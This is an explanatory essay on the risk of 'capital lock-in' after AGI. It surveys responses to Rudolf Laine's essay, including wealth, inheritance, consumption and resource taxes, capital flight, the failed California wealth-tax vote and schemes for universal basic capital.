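# Remedies for capital lock-in after AGI: responses to Rudolf Laine's essay

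## Laine's argument and the disputes over it

Capital lock-in is a possible condition of society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work people do. What people or their ancestors owned when AI replaced labour would permanently determine their relative wealth and power, ending social mobility. Much of the current debate about it goes back to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay Rudolf Laine published on 28 December 2024 under the name L Rudolf L. The essay also appeared on his Substack newsletter as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", and a modified version later became part of a longer series, The Intelligence Curse.

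Laine uses "capital" broadly, for factories, data centres, software and other produced means of production, and for the money that can buy them. He assumes the arrival of what he calls labour-replacing AI, which does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work has almost no market value. He asks who would hold power if this happened, without trying to show that it will, and concludes that existing differences in wealth would harden into a permanent order. He offers no worked-out remedy. He wrote "I don't know" about how to keep ambition alive in such a world, and added that people would probably have to augment themselves eventually to keep up with the machines.

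### The steps of the argument

Laine argues that today it is easy to buy machines but hard to hire outstanding people. His main example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and, by his account, had much more money for most of its history, yet fell far behind. (A commenter on the essay disputes the funding claim, saying that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin.) Rich buyers often cannot recognise talent in a field they do not know, such talent is scarce, and the best people tend to care more about their work than about the pay. Laine argues that AI workers remove all of these obstacles, so that money converts directly into results. Once one AI has proved to be a good researcher, anyone with enough hardware can run copies of it, competition among the copies pushes the price down, and the AI has no artistic vision or sense of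 mission that would make it turn the job down.

Most people, meanwhile, lose their main source of bargaining power. Workers can strike and soldiers can threaten a coup, so governments have to keep enough of them content. Laine argues more broadly that since the industrial revolution, states have needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class to compete, which gave them selfish reasons to provide schools and a good deal of freedom. A state that runs on AI labour has no such reason. It might still pay a universal basic income (UBI), regular cash payments to everyone, but it would do so out of goodwill, while rivals could spend the same money on more AI. Laine's best hope is democracy, which already gives each person an equal say, though he notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

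Laine's argument depends heavily on this step, and the evidence for it is thin. Laine later listed it among the open questions, asking how far competition between states explains why modern institutions treat people decently, and in which AGI scenarios that explanation would stop working.

He then goes through the ways people without money or position have changed the world. Current AI tools have made entrepreneurship easier, but a venture fund with labour-replacing AI could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a founder. Laine expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because good ideologies were rare, and AI could produce them in bulk. Politics is affected least, because voters probably want human politicians and politicians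 write the rules about what AI may do.

Deliberate redistribution could in principle undo all this, but Laine thinks it unlikely. He relies on the historian Walter Scheidel, whose book *The Great Leveler* traces inequality from the Stone Age onward and argues that only violent shocks have reduced it much: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Laine adds that governments racing to build AI will be courting the owners of capital, so it will be a poor time to start taxing them heavily. He allows for one exception, a new political movement that grows quickly, perhaps because people without jobs have time for politics.

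The economic historian Daniel Waldenström (2024) finds that wealth has become less concentrated over the past century in all the Western countries he covers, though it has been concentrating again in the United States. The main cause was new wealth among the lower and middle classes, held in houses and pensions, rather than losses among the rich, which mattered less. He describes this process as "lifting the bottom" in Human Progress' *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*. If he is right, Laine was wrong to suppose that large reductions in inequality require a catastrophe. But people bought those houses and funded those pensions largely out of wages. Labour-replacing AI would close this peaceful route, so Waldenström's history supports Laine's conclusion about as well as Scheidel's does, unless governments find a way to give people capital they did not earn.

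### Plenty without mobility

Laine does not expect the losers to be poor, at least if growth is fast. He imagines American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to foreigners, and calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times for that 1% to provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. His arithmetic is sound, since giving $500,000 to each of eight billion people would take $4 quadrillion. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by 65,536, which Laine rounds to 70,000, so the 1% would have to start at about $61 billion and the whole at about $6.1 trillion, roughly what American billionaires owned at the time. The weak point is how long this would take, which is eight years if wealth doubles every six months but about 375 years if it grows 3% a year. Laine accepts that material comfort could also be a problem if growth is slower or if much of the world loses power during the transition.

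Laine's best case is a society like Norway, but static, more unequal and much richer, with AI in place of oil. The proceeds reach everyone, and people live very well. They can still compete for standing among friends and in local politics, but hardly anyone without a lot of capital can affect the wider world, and those who matter owe their position to something a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form an aristocracy with almost unchecked power. In the worst case, humanity slowly dies out as institutions keep choosing AI power over human welfare.

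Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, is mostly untroubled by the Norwegian version. If the political order were stable, he would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now and a life without ageing while somebody else owned galaxies. He does take seriously the worry that great wealth turns into power over others. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (July 2026) gives a different reason to care about the inequality. A person soon has enough mansions, but a galaxy's usable energy can provide computation and years of life, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. That prospect is far from any decision people face now. The concern about power is closer to what Laine had in mind, and it applies at much smaller scales of wealth.

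About a year after the essay came out, Laine reviewed it and complained that many readers had missed the point. They had discussed whether to save money before AGI and how bad inequality between people is, while he had been writing about power, ambition and dynamism. Institutions survive by being good at gathering power, and AGI changes what they need to do this. Laine considers ambition the main means by which human effort moves the world somewhere that vested interests would not have taken it. Dynamism matters because moral and social progress often comes from someone below challenging whoever is on top. He also argued, as he had not in the essay, that the longer a social order lasts, the more its members learn to exploit its quirks. In the past, collapse or invasion eventually cleared that away, but an AI-run economy might postpone the collapse indefinitely and let the decay go on.

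The misreading contributed to a Silicon Valley meme about having a few years left to "escape the permanent underclass". In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander named Laine's essay among the meme's sources in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, and urged people not to waste those years on getting rich. Laine quoted him with approval in the review. He had already written in the essay that he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it.

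### Whether shares freeze or diverge

Laine writes of a "permanent advantage" for those who hold capital when AI replaces labour, but he does not work out whether the gap between them and everyone else would stay the same or grow. Alexander answered the essay in an earlier post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his restatement of the argument, the gap stays the same because everyone has access to about equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, and each person's share of the total does not change. He also gave reasons to doubt this outcome. For example, fortunes shrink when heirs divide them, and people who had collected and invested a UBI for a thousand years would be far richer than anyone born later, so the sharpest inequality might be between generations.

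In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for divergence in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They reach the same problem as Laine, but start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because labour and capital have been complements in production, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, for example. As the rich accumulate more capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise, so the concentration corrects itself. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, has stayed between about 20% and 40% in developed countries.

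Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital shrinks the capital share if the elasticity is below 1 and raises it if the elasticity is above 1. Most estimates are well below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to push the elasticity above 1, because robots can remain useful without people to operate them, so accumulation would no longer correct a rising capital share.

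They list four conditions under which income inequality would level off after full automation: everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return, and nobody suffers shocks to their wealth. Even then, it would level off at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when one person has everything, and the highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They doubt that the conditions on saving and returns would hold, because the rich have tended to save more and some of the best investments, especially shares in young private companies, are open only to large investors.

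A small example shows how much this matters. Take two fortunes, one of 10 and one of 1, whose owners live entirely off their capital. A fortune that earns a return *r* and whose owner saves a fraction *s* of the income grows by *s* × *r* a year. After *t* years the ratio between the two is

10 × ((1 + *s*₁*r*₁) / (1 + *s*₂*r*₂))^*t*,

where 1 marks the richer owner and 2 the poorer.

| Return per year | Richer saves | Poorer saves | Ratio after 50 years |
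|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for both | 100% | 100% | 10 to 1 |
| 20% for both | 90% | 50% | about 335 to 1 |
| 22% for the richer, 20% for the poorer | 100% | 100% | about 23 to 1 |
| 5% for both | 90% | 50% | about 26 to 1 |
| 20% for both | 50% | 90% | about 1 to 3.3 |

Alexander's version assumes that both owners save everything. If the richer owner instead saves 90% and the poorer 50%, the poorer owner's fortune still grows 117-fold in 50 years, which fits Laine's point that the losers need not be poor, but its share of the combined total falls from 9% to 0.3%.

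If the poorer owner is the thrifty one, the poorer fortune overtakes the richer after about 33 years, so the model does not strictly imply lock-in. A commenter on Laine's essay similarly observed that people differ in patience and that the patient would slowly gain influence. In practice, few people could catch up this way. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have nothing to compound, and the poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to profit from automation. They also expect what they call "wealth churn" to end. At present, founders and early employees capture much of the growth of new companies, which stops the biggest new fortunes from all going to people who were already rich. Once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital, their owners will collect that growth too.

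Trammell took the argument further in June 2026, in a conversation that Patel hosted with Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell said that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more and in the long run own most of the wealth. Imas answered that if most people do come to feel they have enough, the return on capital will fall and even the rich will have less reason to keep investing. Great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries, but Patel said this was because they died. Trammell added that some people have always accumulated wealth without stopping, but their heirs squandered it or their foundations spent it. The outcome therefore depends largely on how long people live and how tightly trusts can bind their descendants, and economic theory does not settle either question.

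### Returns, bottlenecks and upstarts

Within weeks of Trammell and Patel's essay, the economist Brian Albrecht objected that they had moved too quickly from a rising capital share to one of 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds the rise plausible but argues that the share can reach 100% only if machines substitute perfectly for people in every task or capital grows without bound. Capital can grow without bound only if the next machine always earns more than savers require, however many machines already exist. Savers want perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting, plus compensation for the machine's loss of value. Fast AI progress increases that loss because next year's model makes this year's hardware obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value a year, new machines must always earn about 33% a year. If a shortage of land or energy pushes the return below that level, accumulation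 stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

This is a strong objection to limitless divergence. In the example of the two fortunes, cutting the return from 20% to 5% lowers the ratio after 50 years from 335 to 26. The objection is much weaker against lock-in. In Albrecht's benchmark model, households stop adding to their capital once the return only just compensates them for waiting. If all are equally patient, each then keeps what it has, and the distribution freezes, as in Alexander's version. Concentration also doesn't require endless accumulation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the stock of capital settles into a steady ratio to output, because owners save most of the extra income they earn whenever capital is scarce, but lasting differences in returns still produce a very rich group at the top. On Albrecht's path, workers continue to receive 20% or 30% of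 income, which would loosen lock-in because people could save some of it and rise. Laine's starting assumption rules out most of that income, so he and Albrecht mainly disagree about how completely AI will replace human work.

A commenter on Laine's essay objected to the word "capital". They argued that once AI makes labour cheap, value will move to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals, and competition for it will split the existing powers. They also argued that companies like Walmart and Amazon need customers with money, so they would have reason to oppose companies that do not. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital. The commenter answered that ice cream trucks are capital too, but owning one is nothing like owning a rare earth refinery.

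Both are right, which leaves less reason for hope than the commenter suggests. A shift in bottlenecks can ruin some rich people and enrich others without giving anyone who owns nothing a way to gain capital. It can also damage large fortunes less than it once did. Patel suggested in the June conversation that the Rockefellers' heirs do not own everything today partly because it was hard to invest in the whole economy before index funds existed, so a family that missed the few industries that mattered fell behind. An owner who can invest in every possible bottleneck does not have to guess which one will matter. Trammell thinks such broad investing is already fairly easy, since private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies above the smallest size. The commenter's point about rival business interests is stronger, because companies that depend on human customers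 could be useful allies for a while.

The commenter also pointed out that AI is already an equalising force. A competent user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can now match the output of a traditional legal team, so a rich opponent can no longer win just by overwhelming the other side with paperwork. Laine agreed and called this a big positive effect.

Another commenter asked why incumbents would start winning when companies with far more money and talent regularly lose to newcomers today. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had its own chips, data centres and enormous amounts of data, yet at the time of the comment it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Laine relies on the same fact when he uses SpaceX as an example of an upstart. He explains it by saying that money cannot buy the right people, a problem that copyable AI workers would solve. But large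 companies also lose because they are slow or because they protect the products they already sell, and hiring a million excellent AI workers would not obviously fix either problem. To that extent, Laine is too confident when he writes that "upstarts will not defeat them". It is harder to say whether someone who began with little could build a future upstart. That would depend on how much computing power a challenger needed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both needed billions of dollars from investors.

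## Taxing capital, inheritance and spending

Laine mentions redistribution mainly to explain why he thinks it unlikely, so the detailed tax proposals come from people who had different starting points. Trammell and Patel started from Piketty's work and favour his main recommendation, a high tax on capital whose rate rises with the owner's wealth. They also consider taxes on large inheritances, a minimum spending rule and taxes on natural resources. Other economists replied that governments should tax consumption instead of capital.

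### A progressive tax on capital

A fortune grows by the income its owner saves, so a tax can slow concentration by taking more from owners who save more or earn higher returns. In the earlier example of two fortunes, both families earned 20% a year, but the richer saved 90% of its income and the poorer 50%. One fortune grew 18% a year and the other 10%. A tax at rate *t* on the richer family's capital income makes the two growth rates equal when

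0.9 × 20% × (1 − *t*) = 0.5 × 20%,

which gives a *t* of about 44%. The ratio then stays at 10 to 1 instead of reaching 335 to 1 after 50 years.

The return cancels out of this equation, so 44% is the right rate whatever capital earns. A wealth tax, which is charged on what a person owns, would have to change with the return. To hold the ratio steady, it would have to take about 2% of the richer fortune each year at a 5% return, 9% at a 20% return and 44% at a 100% return. A wealth tax fixed at 2% before an AI boom would do little to hold the ratio steady once returns rose.

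High tax rates have precedents. In *Final Response*, the economists Saez and Zucman put the average top rate of American income tax from 1930 to 1980 at 78%, and say it was meant to reduce the concentration of income, not to raise money. But that rate applied only to income above a threshold. The 44% rate in the example has to apply to all the growth in a fortune, including gains on shares the owner has not sold, which income taxes usually don't tax.

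The main drawback is slower growth. Today growth comes mostly from technology that makes workers more productive, so a country that saves less ends up poorer than it could have been but still grows at about the same rate. If capital is the only input, output grows only as fast as the capital stock, so lower saving permanently reduces the growth rate. In the example, if whoever receives the tax revenue spends it all, the two fortunes together after 50 years are about one-thirtieth of what they would have been without the tax. The tax does not make the poorer family's fortune grow faster, so that family benefits only if it receives some of the revenue.

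Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they want ownership, and the power that comes with it, to stay in many hands. They see little other reason to keep private property in a fully automated economy, since the state could otherwise own all the capital and divide the output equally. Mowshowitz doubts that the tax would do as little damage as its supporters hope. Robots might work just as hard under a heavy tax, but whoever directs them would give them different goals. He adds that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort in such a rich world. People who care only about living standards therefore have no reason to support a heavy tax, but it could still serve Laine's concern, which is to limit differences in wealth and power.

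Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of a capital tax for as long as their work has value. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax. Under a 44% tax, capital must earn about 7% before tax, so savers invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Even an agreement among all countries would not prevent this, because savers can escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Under Laine's assumptions, people would earn hardly any wages after AGI, so the tax could not lower them much. The objection matters more for deciding when to introduce the tax, since a government that did so decades too early could cut wages while people were still able to save from them.

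### Inheritance and minimum spending

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps by giving every newborn a starting sum. They expect this to reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive would, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about what they can spend themselves. They cite an estimate that around half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned.

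An inheritance tax has to undo a lifetime of divergence at once. Over a 30-year generation, the ratio between the two fortunes grows from 10 to 1 to about 82 to 1, so the tax would have to take about 88% of the richer estate to restore the original ratio. With a century between deaths, the ratio passes 11,000 to 1 and the necessary rate is 99.9%. Mowshowitz expects the very rich not to die at all, which would leave no inheritances to tax. Even if they do die, he thinks a rate high enough to matter would badly distort people's behaviour. Trammell and Patel expect many parents to hand over their wealth early once children cannot earn a living, so the tax would have to cover gifts as well.

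A minimum spending rule, unlike an inheritance tax, would apply during people's lifetimes. American foundations must already spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals. If the richer family in the example had to spend half its income, its fortune would grow 10% a year, like the poorer family's. The required percentage of assets would have to rise with returns, because someone who earns 20% and spends 5% still gets 15% richer every year. Trammell and Patel describe the rule as a "somewhat ham-fisted" 100% tax on saving above some level, but they like that it is simple and that politicians need not call it a tax. They also suggest that people with the least wealth might need a maximum spending rate, to stop them from using up the assets that they and their heirs will have to live on.

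Mowshowitz asks what would count as spending, and expects the rule to cause enormous waste as owners consume things just to comply. Trammell and Patel concede that some owners would choose spending that is close to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz's objection is convincing, because the 44% tax holds the ratio just as steady and lets the state give the money to other people instead of making the rich consume it.

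### Land and other natural resources

Taxes on land and minerals avoid the two main problems with taxing capital, because the amount of land does not shrink when a government taxes it and landlords cannot take it abroad. But these taxes cannot raise enough money. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and a tax cannot collect more than the resource earns. If an acre rents for at most $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it once the annual tax exceeds $1,000. Assessors must also separate the value of the land from improvements such as irrigation, which owners would stop making if the tax on them were too high.

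The share is higher if it includes city land, which is valuable because other people are nearby. It could eventually approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels fill the available space, though Trammell and Patel think this may be a long way off. Mowshowitz supports resource taxes as an efficient way to fund a government but says they would not solve inequality. He adds that a resource tax becomes hard to distinguish from a wealth tax if people come to own galaxies.

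In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) extend the idea to other things whose supply is fixed, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets, and to monopoly profits, which could be large if a few companies dominate AI. In principle, a government can tax such income at very high rates without discouraging useful investment, because the owner would receive it without doing anything extra. But such income is hard to identify. For example, the known deposits of a rare earth mineral look fixed, but companies find more when they have a reason to search.

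### Taxing consumption instead

Disagreeing with Trammell and Patel, the economist Tom Holden argued that this cost to growth will make capital taxes less desirable as labour's share of income falls. He would tax consumption, because he thinks people's consumption matters, rather than their wealth. Tyler Cowen, who quotes him in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), suggests heavier taxes on good homes, health care and luxuries such as paintings and yachts.

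The advantage of a consumption tax is that it need not discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 20% a year. Under a 100% consumption tax, each dollar of goods costs another dollar in tax, so the $100 buys $50 of goods now or $60 next year. Waiting still brings 20% more. A 50% tax on capital income would cut that reward to 10%. Korinek and Lockwood derive the same result from the condition for a household to be content with its saving:

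*u*′(*c*₀) / (1 + *x*) = *β* × *u*′(*c*₁) / (1 + *x*) × (1 + (1 − *k*) × *r*).

Here *u*′(*c*₀) and *u*′(*c*₁) are the value of a little more consumption this year and next, *β* is the weight the household gives to next year, and *r* is the return. The consumption tax rate *x* appears on both sides, so it cancels, while the capital-income tax rate *k* remains and makes saving less attractive.

A constant consumption tax at rate *x* has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate *x*/(1 + *x*). The 100% tax is therefore like taking half of everyone's wealth at the start. In Korinek and Lockwood's model without labour, a government that raised the rate without limit and divided the revenue equally would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without slowing growth. They do not expect this to work so well in practice, because people would evade a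 very high tax or produce more at home. They find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit.

In January 2026 Trammell added a note to the essay accepting much of this. In a simple economy where capital is the only input, he wrote, a flat consumption tax causes no inefficiency if the revenue is paid out in equal sums. But if large investors earn higher returns than small ones, wealth still concentrates, and in the long run it does so completely. If two families saved everything but earned different returns, the gap in their wealth would still grow, and a consumption tax would collect nothing from either. To limit inequality in wealth itself, Trammell argues, future taxes must take a larger share of larger fortunes. A progressive consumption tax could do this, but if the rich expected a later government to lower the rate, they might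 wait to spend.

Holden has the better case if inequality matters only through what people consume. But owners can also use wealth to gain influence, even if they consume little, and this is the kind of advantage Laine fears. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), a law review article on present-day taxes that arose separately from this debate, argues that people value wealth itself as well as what it buys, so consumption taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality.

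Korinek and Lockwood, who also came to the subject independently of Laine, think the best tax depends on how far automation has gone. They distinguish three stages: the present economy, one in which human labour has lost its importance but people still consume most of the output, and one in which AI systems absorb a growing share of that output.

| Economy | Labour tax | Consumption tax | Capital tax |
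|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| After labour | None | Main | Supporting |
| Dominated by AGI | None | None | Main |

Labour taxes go first because there is too little left to tax. In their model the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the capital share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit falls from 50% of output at a capital share of one third to about 10% at a capital share of 90%. Consumption taxes could replace the lost revenue for a time. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5% would raise everything the United States now collects in tax.

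Consumption taxes fail in turn if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Cowen's suggestions would tax people but not AIs. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem at this stage to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now gives people more to consume but leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to about 11% in a version where people are less willing to shift consumption between years and the capital would otherwise grow 20% a year. Neither rate is meant to spread ownership. With a 4% tax, the AI capital would still grow about 15% a year, and people would live on a fixed share of it while somebody or something else controlled the rest.

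### Capital flight

A country that taxes capital heavily may lose it to one that does not. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 20% this takes a little over two years, and at 100% less than one.

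These figures assume that equipment lasts. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used for AI, lose 30% of their value a year. Even at a 5% return, an investor who replaces worn-out equipment only in the low-tax country would have twice as much there as in the high-tax country after one year. Full automation also removes the need to build near skilled workers, and new technology might let owners put factories in international waters or in space, where no country can tax them.

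Countries can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel point out that such threats work because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. A haven full of self-sufficient robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about enforcement on Earth, because major powers can restrict the movement of capital and impose their will on weaker countries. He may be right at the start, when the major powers still hold most of the capital, but this becomes less certain the longer they take to agree.

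Governments could also tax owners no matter where their capital is, since people are more reluctant to move themselves than their factories. Saez and Zucman propose that the United States keep taxing billionaires who made their fortunes there, even after they give up citizenship. This would stop owners from escaping the tax by moving, but tax officials would still need foreign governments to tell them what the owners hold.

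### Countries without AI wealth

None of these taxes would do much for countries that own little AI capital. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they could import equipment and techniques that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines can run without workers. Incomes per person would then roughly follow the amount of capital each country started with, so lock-in would apply to nations as well as families.

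Natural resources offer a few countries a way out. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But if natural resources continue to earn 5% of world income, even giving the poorest countries every mine and oil field in the world would bring them only about that much. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

A poor country could at least tax the AI services its people buy. Korinek and Lockwood suggest adding this tax to existing sales taxes. The AI company would not need factories or data centres in the country for the tax to apply. But the revenue would depend on people having money to spend, and wages would no longer provide it. Larger transfers would have to come from taxpayers in rich countries. Trammell and Patel think such transfers would become more valuable than foreign redistribution is today, but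 call the hope for them "even more utopian" than a worldwide capital tax.

### Whether voters would support it

Responding to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander calls it "pretty likely" that a democracy would tax the rich after AGI. Voters tolerate large fortunes now partly because capitalism drives growth, but they might feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Taxes that pushed the return on capital below the economy's growth rate would eventually make everyone equal. But he sees little use in campaigning for a wealth tax today, because powerful politicians and economists are already doing so and losing. He would rather make sure that the government in charge after AGI is still democratic.

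Californians rejected a much milder tax, Proposition 40, in November 2026. It would have taken a one-time 5% of the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. The count reported on 9 November was 52.8% to 47.2% against. Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, also opposed the tax.

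Billionaires had put a countermeasure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). It bans new state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it. It was ahead by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). Yet Californians also voted to indefinitely extend a tax increase on incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

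Proposition 40's failure gives some support to Alexander's view that campaigning now is unpromising. It failed in a heavily Democratic state, in a good year for Democrats, even though it was far weaker than the tax needed to stop the two fortunes from diverging. A one-time 5% tax on a fortune that grows 18% a year sets it back by less than four months. Voters who accept high taxes on income may still reject taxes on wealth, and most of the growth in the largest fortunes may never appear as taxable income.

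The vote is much weaker evidence about what people would choose after AGI. Most Californian voters still depend on wages, and the state depends on income tax from rich residents who can move to Nevada without leaving the country. A national electorate without wages would have less to lose from a tax and more to gain. Mowshowitz thought the proposal would destroy San Francisco as a technology centre, but he expects heavy redistribution if people keep democratic control in a world of extreme inequality. The close result also doesn't show whether the money decided the vote, because opposition from Newsom and other prominent Democrats may have mattered as much.

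Proposition 42 is a reason not to leave the whole matter until later. Its backers used their wealth to make future wealth taxes harder to pass, while voters still had jobs and could strike. A later majority can repeal it, and the union plans to try again in 2028, but each such protection leaves a post-AGI electorate more to undo.

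## Giving everyone a share of the capital

A government that taxes capital can give people cash or a claim on the capital itself. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control over capital citizens would get. Both work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies the development of AI. They do not discuss Laine's essay, but they share his concern about what happens to people's power once their labour has little value.

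### From philanthropy to shut-down switches

Philanthropy gives citizens the least control, and universal basic income gives them the second least. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Universal basic capital gives each person their own income-producing assets, such as shares. In the most extreme version, people would also hold a device that could shut down their machines.

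| Scheme | Who owns the capital | Who votes the shares | What citizens receive | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | Rich owners | Gifts | Donors stop giving |
| UBI | Private owners | Private owners | Cash | Government cuts the payments or cannot collect the taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Officials | Cash or public services | Government keeps the returns or sells the assets |
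| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | Shares and dividends | Citizens sell, or government confiscates |
| Basic capital with switches | Citizens | Citizens | Income, and the power to stop the machines | Someone seizes the machines or disables the switches |

With a UBI, people can influence companies only by electing governments that tax and regulate those companies. A state that owns shares can also vote at shareholder meetings, and it keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad, where a tax might not reach. Basic capital gives those votes and dividends directly to citizens. Trammell and Ho admit that this does not necessarily give citizens more influence than state ownership, since a democratic state voting one large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could.

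The usual objection to UBI is that it relies on a state that no longer needs its people. Industrialisation brought workers into cities and led many of them to learn to read, which made it easier for them to strike when rulers refused them the vote. If AI removes those conditions, democracy may eventually end, and the payments with it. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly but also disabled people. This arrangement can sustain itself because taxes fund the courts that punish anyone who stops paying them.

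The example of the elderly is weaker than it looks, because most pensioners used to work and today's workers support them partly in the expectation of needing a pension themselves. Disabled people who have never worked are a better example, but they are a small minority, and the workers who support them still have bargaining power. The Gulf monarchies come closer to Laine's scenario. They have supported their citizens with oil money for decades while giving them little say in government, which suggests that UBI could last without protecting people's power.

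The switches are meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Patel had argued that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and a switch would give citizens a limited, legal power to destroy. Trammell and Ho include the switches mainly to show how far the principle could go, and warn of immense risks if the idea were carried out badly. If each of a million people could shut down part of the power grid, a few probably would, out of anger or because someone had threatened them. Requiring thousands of people to act together would reduce that risk, but they would then have to organise, as strikers do.

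People could buy shares with their UBI, so it is not obvious why the state should give them shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by the rich, including people who would rather have the cash. And the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

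A single grant of shares would not narrow the gap permanently. In the earlier example of fortunes growing 18% and 10% a year, a grant that doubled the poorer fortune would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 5:1, but the ratio would return to 10:1 after about ten years. The government could forbid people to sell their shares, but it would also have to stop them from spending all the dividends, and people without wages need something to live on. Basic capital therefore needs regular new grants, or taxes on the largest fortunes, to keep the gap from reopening.

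### Letting small investors earn more

Part of the gap comes from unequal returns. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, because they could hire better managers and reach more investments. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has also risen, from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. More of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that becomes less valuable if the company explains it publicly. Small investors on a public market offer less for such a company's shares because they can't examine it privately, as large investors can.

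AI might make such companies easier to value, but extreme inequality would make valuation harder by leaving companies little reason to go public. They do so partly to reach more investors, which would matter little if a few people held nearly all the money.

Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest savers' deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance. This would pool small savings into sums large enough for private investments, but taxpayers would bear some of the losses. The two also suggest making it easier for fast-growing companies to go public, or harder for them to stay private, by changing the regulations or taxing public and private companies differently.

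In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the Open Global Investment model, which applies a similar idea to AGI itself. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors anywhere in the world. This would let people in countries without an AI industry own part of an AI company, which a national tax or fund would not do.

Equal returns would remove one source of divergence. In the earlier example, a gap of two percentage points more than doubled the ratio in 50 years. But better investments don't help people with no money to invest, so access to them would have to come with a grant. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and the figure is surely higher in most poor countries.

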